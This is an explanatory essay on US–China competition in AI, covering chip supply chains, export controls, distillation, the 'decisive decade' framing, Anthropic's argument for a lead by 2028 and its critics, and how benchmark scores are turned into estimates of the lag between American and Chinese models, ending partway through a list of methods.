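# The "decisive decade" in US–China technology competition, and what an AI lead is worth

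## What are the United States and China competing over in AI?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats AI as a source of military and economic strength. Their rivalry in AI is part of a wider competition that also includes telecommunications, batteries, biotechnology and trade. Since 2022, American officials have called the 2020s the "decisive decade" of that competition, and AI companies later adopted similar language.

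*How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of essays by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues for the Council on Foreign Relations (an American think tank), describes several contests between the United States and China running at once. In that collection, Jessica Brandt separates building the most capable models from getting armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt them, and treats shaping international norms as a further contest. Michael Horowitz points to foreign markets, where companies from both countries want to sell. Chan (2026) adds robots and other physical products, and the chip industry, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April testimony to a House of Representatives committee.

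The two countries are competing in many areas because AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology, one that improves over time and has uses in most sectors. The same chips can train a customer-service chatbot or a model that searches for vulnerabilities in an enemy's software. This range of uses also means that a country can lead in one area and trail in another.

### What goes into a frontier model

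A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or "weights". An algorithm sets these weights during training by checking the model's output on an enormous set of examples and slightly adjusting the weights whenever the output is wrong.

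The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

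Compute, meaning the chips and computing time used to train and run models, is probably the easiest input for governments to restrict, because chips are physical goods made in a handful of factories. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Running a trained model also takes compute, particularly for the many recent models that work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A country short of chips therefore has trouble serving users as well as training models.

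Data comes largely from the internet, and workers have to clean, filter and label it. Developers increasingly add synthetic data, which other programs generate.

Better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same chips. For example, Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but it saves a great deal of computation by splitting much of its network into 896 "experts" and activating only 16 at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that this and other changes together gave the model about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the company's earlier K2.

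Such ideas come from a fairly small pool of researchers, and China has a large share of them. By Chan's account, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

AI also requires a lot of electricity. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to the research group Epoch AI. A hundred thousand of them need about 100 megawatts, not including cooling, and the largest American data centers are now reaching a gigawatt, ten times that. China has electricity to spare. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, Chan told the committee, while American developers complain of waiting for power.

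### One chip, from design to data center

Frontier AI models depend on chips that companies in several countries help make. Nvidia, a California company, designs its Blackwell chips but has no factory that could make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers using a process it calls 4NP. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them.

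TSMC then cuts the wafer into individual processors, or logic dies. These calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data, so each one needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI describes as stacks of memory chips that sit next to the logic die inside the same package. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make these stacks. TSMC mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon that connects them, a step called advanced packaging. Contract manufacturers in Taiwan then build the finished modules into full racks with their own cooling, power supply and networking, according to the online guide *NVIDIA supply chain*. A cloud company or an AI lab buys the racks and installs them in a data center.

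A shortage at any one step in making AI chips holds up all the others. In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Manufacturers could make plenty of processors that year but lacked the packaging and memory to turn more of them into AI chips. Suppliers have benefited from the shortage. Leaving aside state-owned firms, no other company in Asia is now worth as much as TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

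Nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from TSMC, mostly from plants in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. A few firms in the United States and friendly countries control the critical steps in chipmaking, so Washington can try to block China's access to them. American restrictions have cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC and kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines out of China. Chinese factories therefore have to make their most advanced chips on older lithography machines, running each wafer through several times. Chan says this severely reduces the share of usable chips and drives up the cost of each one.

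### Export controls, open weights and distillation

Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to named countries. The Commerce Department writes the US controls, and companies must apply for a license to sell controlled items. The controls now also cover remote use of chips. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, even if the data centers are outside China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). People disagree about how well the controls work.

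An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Many of the leading Chinese labs publish their weights. Most of the top American models are closed, so customers send requests over the internet without receiving the model itself. Once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, neither the company nor its government can recall them.

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger "teacher" model's answers to a large number of questions and trains a "student" model to imitate them. Some researchers have got striking results from as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it can spread what the frontier has reached but can't directly push the frontier forward, as Bengio and colleagues point out. It doesn't require open weights, because anyone with an account can collect answers. Anthropic, an American lab,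 has accused three Chinese companies of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy the abilities of its Claude models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Some definitions are stricter. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive may be using different definitions.

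Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work, but since 2026 the word has had a second meaning in Washington. President Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which to him means fake. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, after a summit in September, the White House said he and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed to use "super intelligence" for the technology in general. So when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that humans should be involved in any military decisions that "SI" makes, he meant AI at any level of capability.

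### The balance of power

Scholars of international relations use "balance of power" to mean the distribution of military and economic capability among states, which affects what each can make the others do or refrain from doing. This balance matters because no authority stands above states to protect them. Kenneth Waltz built his account on this condition in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which founded the neorealist school. A government can't be sure what its rivals intend, now or in ten years, so it pays attention to what they could do.

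Scholars disagree about what happens when one state pulls ahead. Balance-of-power theory predicts that other states will feel threatened and respond by arming themselves or forming an alliance, and many of its adherents think that rough equality between rival camps keeps the peace. In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski argued instead that peace is safest under a clear imbalance, and that war becomes more likely as a strong and dissatisfied challenger draws level with the leading state. If Organski is right, a large and secure American lead in AI might be stabilizing, but a balance-of-power theorist would expect the same lead to provoke China and perhaps worry other countries too.

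Both sides of that dispute have reason to watch the trend in power as well as its present level. Suppose one of two states holds 60% of their combined capability today but expects to hold 45% in ten years. If it strikes a bargain now, its rival could demand new terms once it is stronger, and no promise made today can rule that out. The declining state may therefore prefer to act while it is ahead. The political scientist James Fearon described this "commitment problem" in 1995 as one reason states fight wars that leave both of them worse off.

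AI makes such trends hard to judge. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but they can learn little about an AI model from a photograph of the data center where it runs. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use internally and don't release.

### The main actors

In the United States, the White House sets the direction and the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. Administration officials disagree about selling American chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favored it, while Bessent has taken a harder line, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump said in November that he wanted only "older chips" to go there. Congress can write controls into law, and it presses the administration through hearings, such as the one where Chan testified before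 a House committee devoted to competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

The leading American labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are private companies or parts of one, and they depend on a few giant cloud firms for data centers. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of them and would like to sell more to China, so its commercial interests can conflict with government policy.

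In China the central actor is the party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government it runs. It steers through five-year plans, subsidies and public investment funds, including a new $138 billion national fund for venture capital. But private companies build the models. They are the main engines of China's AI economy, as Adam Segal writes in the collection by McGuire and colleagues, and Beijing has to balance its need for them against its wish that they serve national self-reliance.

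DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, are start-ups that develop frontier-class models with far less compute than their American rivals. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, which developers around the world download and adapt. Huawei began in telecommunications equipment and is now China's most important designer of AI chips. Chan says it also has the lead role in coordinating the Chinese factories and toolmakers trying to replace foreign suppliers.

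### Chronology

- July 2017: China's government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.
- March 2021: The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018 and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, delivered its final report.
- October 2022: The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. It tightened the rules a year later.
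- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. It had 671 billion parameters but activated only 37 billion of them at each pass, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).
- July 2025: The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan.
- July 2026: Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on July 16 and released the weights on July 27, the date that SemiAnalysis records.
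- September 2026: Xi visited Washington for a three-day summit. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November.
- November 2026: Trump flew to Shenzhen on November 18 for the leaders' third summit of the year, which The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes as warm and short on breakthroughs. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, without giving details. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on November 19, the day the two men met.

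## What does it mean to call this decade decisive?

American officials first called the 2020s the "decisive decade" when talking about the climate. On February 19, 2021, President Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, told the Munich Security Conference that the world was "inside the decisive decade". Finnegan's ABC News article *The decisive decade* (2021) reported Kerry's reasoning that countries had until about 2030 to get onto a path that would cap warming at 1.5 degrees Celsius. In April, Biden credited the idea to scientists (*Remarks by President Biden at the Virtual Leaders Summit on Climate*, 2021). The date had a physical basis, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and a country that starts cutting emissions late can't easily make up for it by cutting harder afterwards.

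The phrase soon spread to other subjects. By September 2021 Biden was calling this a decisive decade "for our world", in *Remarks by President Biden Before the 76th Session of the United Nations* (2021). The next February, the White House's *Indo-Pacific Strategy of the United States* (2022) applied the idea to China. It said that the joint efforts of America and its partners over the next decade would determine whether China succeeded in changing the rules that had benefited the region. Secretary of State Antony Blinken then made the idea a premise of his main speech on China, *The (Biden) Administration's Approach to the People's Republic of China* (2022), on May 26. "President Biden believes this decade will be decisive," he said, before summing up the administration's approach as "invest, align, compete".

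The best-known version is in the White House's *National Security Strategy* (2022), published on October 12. It called the next ten years "the decisive decade" in the competition with China and said that today's choices would determine America's competitive position "long into the future". The document still covered climate, where it said the time to act was also running short. National security adviser Jake Sullivan said at Georgetown University that day that the timelines for the two challenges "align" (White House transcript, 2022). By December, the defense secretary had used the phrase as the title of a speech, *The Decisive Decade* (Austin, 2022).

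It isn't obvious what the administration thought the decade would decide. In his foreword to the strategy, Biden wrote of winning "the competition for the 21st century", but the chapter on China is about setting the terms of a continuing competition, and allows that the two countries can coexist peacefully. The chapter also doesn't explain why the period should be ten years rather than twenty. Kerry could point to a temperature, but the claim about China still needed a mechanism that would make the decade decisive.

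### "As large of a lead as possible"

Sullivan had announced a more concrete change a month before the strategy came out. In a speech on September 16, 2022, he described the old approach to export controls as a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

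A new generation of chips arrives every two or three years, so the old goal of staying two generations ahead meant a lead of four to six years. A government can reach that goal and then let its companies sell anything older. If the goal is to get as far ahead as possible, no lead is enough, and any sale that helps the rival is a setback. Sullivan's stated reason for seeking the largest possible lead was that some technologies are "foundational", meaning that progress in many other fields depends on them. If the 2020s will fix both countries' positions for a long time, the case for a maximum lead is stronger still, because the benefits of each extra year would last.

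The administration restricted chip exports to China three weeks later. Sullivan called those rules "carefully tailored" and used the slogan "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a short list of technologies.

Sullivan named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the three families of technology that would matter most over the coming decade. He spoke two and a half months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI was only one item in the computing family, alongside microelectronics and quantum information systems.

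### Why 2025 to 2030?

Sullivan gave the September speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a privately funded group chaired by Eric Schmidt that grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He congratulated the group on its new report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), which explains much more fully why these years should matter. SCSP wrote that by the end of the decade "we will know" whether free expression or censorship will shape the world.

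SCSP based part of its case on China's prospects, arguing that the country's window of opportunity would close quickly as its demographic and economic trends worsened, "unless technology provides an escape ramp". Meanwhile, China's armed forces were building the ability to invade Taiwan within the decade. Leaders who expect to be weaker later may take bigger risks now, so SCSP thought Beijing might become more willing to take risks before 2030.

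Part of SCSP's case was that companies and countries were about to establish the dominant platforms in AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and new forms of energy, and that much of the world would come to depend on whoever built them. The European Union and China were also writing regulations for digital technology while the United States was still debating its approach, so American firms might have to follow foreign rules. SCSP also pointed to the political calendar, since a new presidential term would start in 2025 and Congress had one full legislative cycle left before then.

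These reasons are less consistent than they seem. If China is heading for decline, the danger is temporary and time favors the United States, which mainly needs to get through the 2020s without a war over Taiwan. If platforms lock in their users, whatever happens by 2030 will last, and a country that only gets through the decade may still have lost. A country worried about the first problem would focus on deterrence in the Taiwan Strait, while one worried about lock-in would spend its money on industry and exports. The "escape ramp" connects the two reasons, because China's decline may never come if AI and robots can replace its missing workers.

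### Is China running out of time?

The historian Hal Brands and the political scientist Michael Beckley had made the argument about decline a year earlier, in *China Is a Declining Power* (2021). They argued that the dangerous moment comes when a challenger's relative power "is peaking and will soon start to fade". The familiar "Thucydides Trap" theory places the danger of war earlier, when a rising power is about to overtake the leading one. Brands and Beckley cite Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 as precedents.

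*The Peril of Peaking Powers* (Beckley, 2023) argues that a long period of fast growth gives a country the means to upset the existing order, and a long slowdown then gives it a motive, because its leaders want to restore growth. This resembles Fearon's commitment problem, in which a state that expects to weaken may prefer to act while it is still strong. The demographic side is hard to dispute. China will lose about 70 million working-age adults between 2020 and 2035 and gain 130 million older people, according to the two men's figures, quoted in China Leadership Monitor. Beckley also gave a military reason to worry about this decade, telling Tufts Now (2022) that the American and Taiwanese armed forces were powerful but hadn't adapted to China's strategy. Erickson (2021) called the 2020s "a decade of danger" and expected China to pass a tipping point between 2030 and 2035.

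*China Hasn't Reached the Peak of Its Power*, a Stanford FSI essay about the supposedly closing window over Taiwan, disputes the premise. If China is still rising, it can wait, and the 2020s are no more dangerous than the 2030s. China hasn't attacked Taiwan in the five years since Brands and Beckley wrote, which is what one would expect whether it was patient or deterred.

Chinese leaders have their own terms for a pivotal period. Since 2017, Xi Jinping has spoken of "great changes unseen in a century", by which he means, among other things, that power is moving from West to East. Jiang Zemin had told the Party Congress in 2002 that the first twenty years of the century would be a period of "strategic opportunity", a stretch of relative calm abroad in which China could concentrate on growing. Xi revised this description at the October 2022 Congress, saying that opportunities now came together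 with risks and challenges.

That sounds less confident than Jiang, but it doesn't suggest that Xi thinks he has only until 2030. He has also said that time and momentum are on China's side, and the Party's main targets for national development fall in 2035 and at mid-century. Believing in the closing window therefore means supposing that Xi sees troubles he doesn't admit to. Erickson supposes that he does, and argues that these troubles help explain his willingness to take risks. Erickson may be right, since leaders do hide bad news, but this assumption makes the thesis hard to check, because both confident and worried statements from Beijing can count as evidence for it.

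### How a decade became two years

From about 2024, AGI became the main reason for urgency. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He thought companies could then run enormous numbers of copies of it as AI researchers, which might compress a decade of progress into a year or less and produce superintelligence by around 2030. A lead of even a few months could then matter militarily.

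Unlike most versions of the claim, Aschenbrenner's also includes an argument for why this decade in particular should be decisive. Progress in the 2020s has come partly from gains that developers can make only once. A company can go from spending $100 million on a training cluster to spending $100 billion, but a second thousandfold increase would cost about as much as the world economy produces in a year. Chip designers can likewise specialize their chips for AI only once. So if the current push doesn't produce AGI by the early 2030s, he reasoned, progress will probably slow and AGI could take much longer to arrive.

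Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tied a similar forecast to export controls. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead in powerful AI, partly by limiting rivals' access to chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for cooperation. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that both the United States and China would have such systems if China could get millions of chips. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

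Anthropic's *2028* (2026), released on May 14, shortened the decisive period to about two years and said the most important decisions were those policymakers would make "this year".

The basis for the claim changed along with the length of the period. The 2022 versions relied on several arguments, including ones about demography, Taiwan, alliances and technical standards, so the claim could survive if one of them failed. The AGI version relies almost entirely on a forecast about one technology, which makes it more specific and easier to refute. If the forecast is right, though, it gives a better reason to hurry than anything in the National Security Strategy.

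### Anthropic's argument, premise by premise

Anthropic compares two scenarios for 2028, one in which American AI models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and one in which Chinese models are almost as advanced. The argument behind these scenarios has seven premises.

1. AI will be transformative by 2028. Anthropic's image is a "country of geniuses in a data center".
2. AI of that kind shifts power, both between governments and their citizens and among states.
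3. The political systems that build the most capable models will shape the rules and norms for AI, and an authoritarian government would shape them badly.
4. Compute largely determines who can build the most capable models, and the United States and its allies have far more of it.
5. Chinese labs have stayed close because they get around chip controls and distill American models.
6. If governments close both routes now, they may secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would then tend to grow.
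7. A large lead is safer than a close contest, because labs under less pressure can test their models more carefully.

Anthropic concludes from these that, starting in 2026, the United States should tighten chip controls, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI.

Anthropic cites Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April, as evidence that transformative AI is close. With the model's help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. That is a large jump in a skill that matters to governments, but AI can test its own results quickly in software, and other work may not speed up as much.

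The claim that AI shifts power has a domestic side and a military side. Authoritarian governments have always depended on people to watch and punish other people, and Anthropic argues that AI could remove this limit on repression. It also expects a government to deploy a new military AI capability "in weeks, not years". The military argument depends on fast adoption, because a lead of one or two years would matter little if armed forces took ten years to absorb new models.

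Anthropic's explanation of how Chinese labs keep up can be tested against events. The American rule on remote access to chips, in force since November 19, partly closes one of the routes Anthropic complained of. If Washington enforces that rule for a year or two and also makes distillation hard, and Chinese labs still keep pace, then talent and better algorithms explain more of their progress than Anthropic allows.

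Anthropic's most important claim is that governments could "lock in" a 12-to-24-month lead. In its favorable scenario, though, China still gets capabilities like those of America's 2028 models in 2029 or 2030, so the lead is a delay. A delay is decisive only if the leader uses it to do something the follower can't later undo. Anthropic's candidates are setting international norms, securing computer systems against attack, winning customers and allies, and using AI to build the next AI so that the lead widens. The last would make the biggest difference, because without it the leader may get little more than a year or two of advantage.

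The unfavorable scenario is also milder than it first looks. In introducing the paper, Anthropic warns of Chinese firms catching up with the frontier "and even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself Chinese models are a few months behind. Anthropic estimated that America led by "at least several months" in May 2026, so its bad outcome for 2028 is not far from how things stood when it published. The outcome is bad mostly because the stakes have risen by then and China has been quick to put its models to use.

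Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it competes with the Chinese labs whose access to chips it wants to cut. It also cautions, as many advocates of racing do not, that calling the competition a "race" can give the false impression of a finish line after which one side has won. It expects an ongoing contest on four fronts: the most capable models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic transition. That is hard to reconcile with its description of 2026 as a "breakaway opportunity", because a contest without a finish line usually gives the trailing side more chances to catch up, unless the leader's advantage compounds.

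### Three claims in one word

To call this decade decisive is to claim that the stakes are high, that the time to act is short, and that the result is hard to reverse. Each of these claims can be true without the others. A farmer has only a few weeks to sow, but can try again next spring. Climate change is hard to reverse, but its harm grows with every year of delay instead of arriving all at once at a deadline. The case for the government to act immediately and accept large sacrifices depends on all three claims. A country that falls behind can catch up later if the result is easy to reverse, and it can wait until it knows more if it has a long time to act.

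Fifth-generation wireless networks, or 5G, prompted a very similar alarm. SCSP wrote in 2022 that Chinese companies had been on their way to controlling network hardware for large parts of the internet, while the United States had no alternative ready to sell. The security stakes were real, because a company that supplies and maintains a network is well placed to spy on it or shut it down. The economic stakes look smaller in hindsight. China built by far the largest 5G network in the world, but that didn't let its companies displace Apple and Google in operating systems and app stores outside China.

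There was fairly little time to act, because phone companies replace their equipment only about every ten years and many were signing contracts around 2020. But the result could still be reversed. Britain let Huawei into part of its 5G network in January 2020, then decided in July that operators must remove the company's equipment by the end of 2027. The government estimated that this would cost up to £2 billion and delay the network by two to three years. Huawei lost customers in Britain, Sweden and several other countries, but it is still the world's largest maker of such equipment.

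Some technological leads in semiconductors have been reversed, and others have not. By the mid-1980s Japanese firms made most of the world's memory chips, Intel had left that business, and a Pentagon advisory board warned in 1987 that the American military would come to depend on foreign suppliers. By 1993 American companies again led in total chip sales, largely because of processors and other designs, and South Korean firms were taking the memory market from Japan. Japan's share of world chip sales fell from about half in 1988 to about a tenth thirty years later. In extreme ultraviolet lithography, however, ASML has kept its lead. Chipmakers have used its machines in commercial production since about 2019, and still no other company sells one.

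How long a lead lasts seems to depend on what a follower can buy or copy. Samsung got started in memory by licensing a design from the American firm Micron and buying machines on the open market. But nobody will sell China an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, and making one takes rare skills at hundreds of specialized suppliers. In AI, a follower can download open weights or distill a closed model, so a lead in models may fade as Japan's lead in memory did. A lead in compute may last longer, because a follower can't copy a chip factory that way.

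The lithography case also suggests that a decisive period is hard to recognize while it is under way. American national laboratories did much of the early research in the 1990s, and the US government let ASML join the project late in that decade. Few people at the time thought they were deciding who would control chipmaking in the 2020s.

### Does the deadline keep moving?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded to Anthropic about two weeks later in an issue of his ChinAI newsletter titled *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that sixteen months later Anthropic was writing about 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says he has heard the whole time that AGI is two years away. He sarcastically predicts that next year's paper will be about the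 limited window before 2030.

The jab is only partly fair. Anthropic wrote that it expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with Amodei's earlier dates. Missed deadlines are a reason to trust a forecaster less, but they don't show that the event isn't coming. Ding makes a stronger point about why the date matters. Export controls have a drawback that grows with time, because they push China to develop its own advanced chips and to build supply chains that later controls can't reach. If AI changes the balance of power within two or three years, China won't have finished this work and the drawback will hardly matter. If the change takes ten years or more, as Ding expects from the slow spread of earlier general-purpose technologies, the controls may have lost much of their force by the time they are most needed.

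Ding also thinks two scenarios are too few. He argues that authoritarian rule would not necessarily spread around the world if China kept pace in AI. He cites the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that the American-built internet failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran, and doubt that Chinese infrastructure would make other governments repressive. He also doubts that the world will divide into an American and a Chinese system. Perplexity, an American start-up, lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and it used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove its censorship.

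Anthropic's four fronts support him here. Anthropic sets political stability aside, but the other three fronts alone would allow eight outcomes if either country could come out ahead on each. Anthropic itself discusses one mixed outcome, in which China has weaker models but gains more by adopting them faster. Presenting only two scenarios makes a policy choice vivid, but it leaves out the worlds in which tighter controls succeed and the United States still loses ground, or in which the controls fail and the United States does fine.

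One reader, who had learned a lot from Ding's book on how technologies spread, replied that Ding wasn't taking seriously the prospect of massive improvement in a short time. Ding had addressed this briefly, describing an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". He reasoned that whole armies and economies would need far longer to make such adjustments.

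The reader has the stronger case on the speed of progress. AI has kept accelerating since May, the leading labs use it for a growing share of their own research, and the joke that AGI is always two years away is less apt than it was in 2017. Faster progress also makes a given delay matter more, since six months at double speed covers what used to take a year. But this is progress in what the models can do, while Ding's doubt about "weeks, not years" concerns how quickly soldiers, officials and managers can reorganize their work, which they have to do before a better model makes their country stronger.

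## Who is ahead, and how is the lead measured?

The United States leads in frontier models. By Epoch AI's measure, American developers built every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025. Leading Chinese developers admit they are behind. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen series, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

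Estimates of the lead vary a lot. In April 2026, Stanford University's annual AI Index put the best Chinese model within 2.7% of the best American one. On May 1, a US government testing center found China's strongest model to be about eight months behind. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the lead was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). These estimates cover much the same generation of models, and they differ mostly because the testers chose different tasks and turned scores into a gap in different ways.

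### Epoch's lag in months

Epoch starts from its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Few models have results for every benchmark, and some benchmarks are much harder than others, so Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on this scale.

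For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model so far and calculates how long it has been since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, for example, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, a lag of 14 months. That was the longest lag in the period. The shortest was four months, and the average was seven.

This kind of lag is backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), contrasts it with a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal if both countries advance at the same steady pace. If the leader has recently sped up, the follower will need longer than the backward-looking lag suggests. Estimating how long an advantage will last requires the forward-looking gap,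 but that gap can only be forecast.

### Was DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, or two?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for the government. CAISI (2026) used a method that examiners developed for comparing students. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

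p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then plots the scores by release date and draws a trend line through each country's best models.

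DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek had presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's tests and got the same result, so the disagreement is about which tests to use. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, close to GPT-5.5. But on a set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

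The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly constant gap, while CAISI shows a widening one. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, on one researcher's personal page (yaroslavvb), converts that index into months and finds that DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 2.2 months behind.

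CAISI's result probably deserves more weight than the two-month figure. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and developers can't easily train for a test they have never seen. Training toward public benchmarks is common. Many labs buy data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. But outsiders can't check a private test, and CAISI's equal weighting gives two-fifths of the total to cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek did badly. The UK's AI Security Institute gave an estimate between the two, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 it had estimated six to ten months.

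### What does a 2.7% gap mean?

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 by 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

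That is a gap of about 40 points, so voters should prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Expressing the gap as a percentage isn't meaningful, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the ranking and the predicted votes would stay the same, but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6%. The comparison over time doesn't suggest that China was catching up either, since DeepSeek's R1 had trailed the leading American model by only 0.4% in February 2025.

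Arena is good at measuring what people like in everyday use, but much worse at separating models by their ability on the hardest tasks, because users have to write a hard request and recognize the better answer. In the week of October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was still tied for third place eight months after its release, slightly ahead of Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.1, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 37 points behind the leader, about the same gap as in March.

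### From points to months

People who agree on the scores can still disagree about the lag. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models scored an average of 8 points below the best closed models on Epoch AI's index, which Epoch equated with a lag of four months. Nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight, so this comparison is close to one between the two countries. But scaling01 estimates that OpenAI's models gain about 14 points a year on the same index. At that pace, gaining 8 points would take about seven months.

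April 23, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, shows where the difference comes from. The Pro version of that model scores 159.4 in Epoch's data. The best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, so the gap was 7.8 points. There are at least three ways to turn this into months:

- **By the long-run pace.** At 14 points a year, a gap of 7.8 points is worth 6.7 months.
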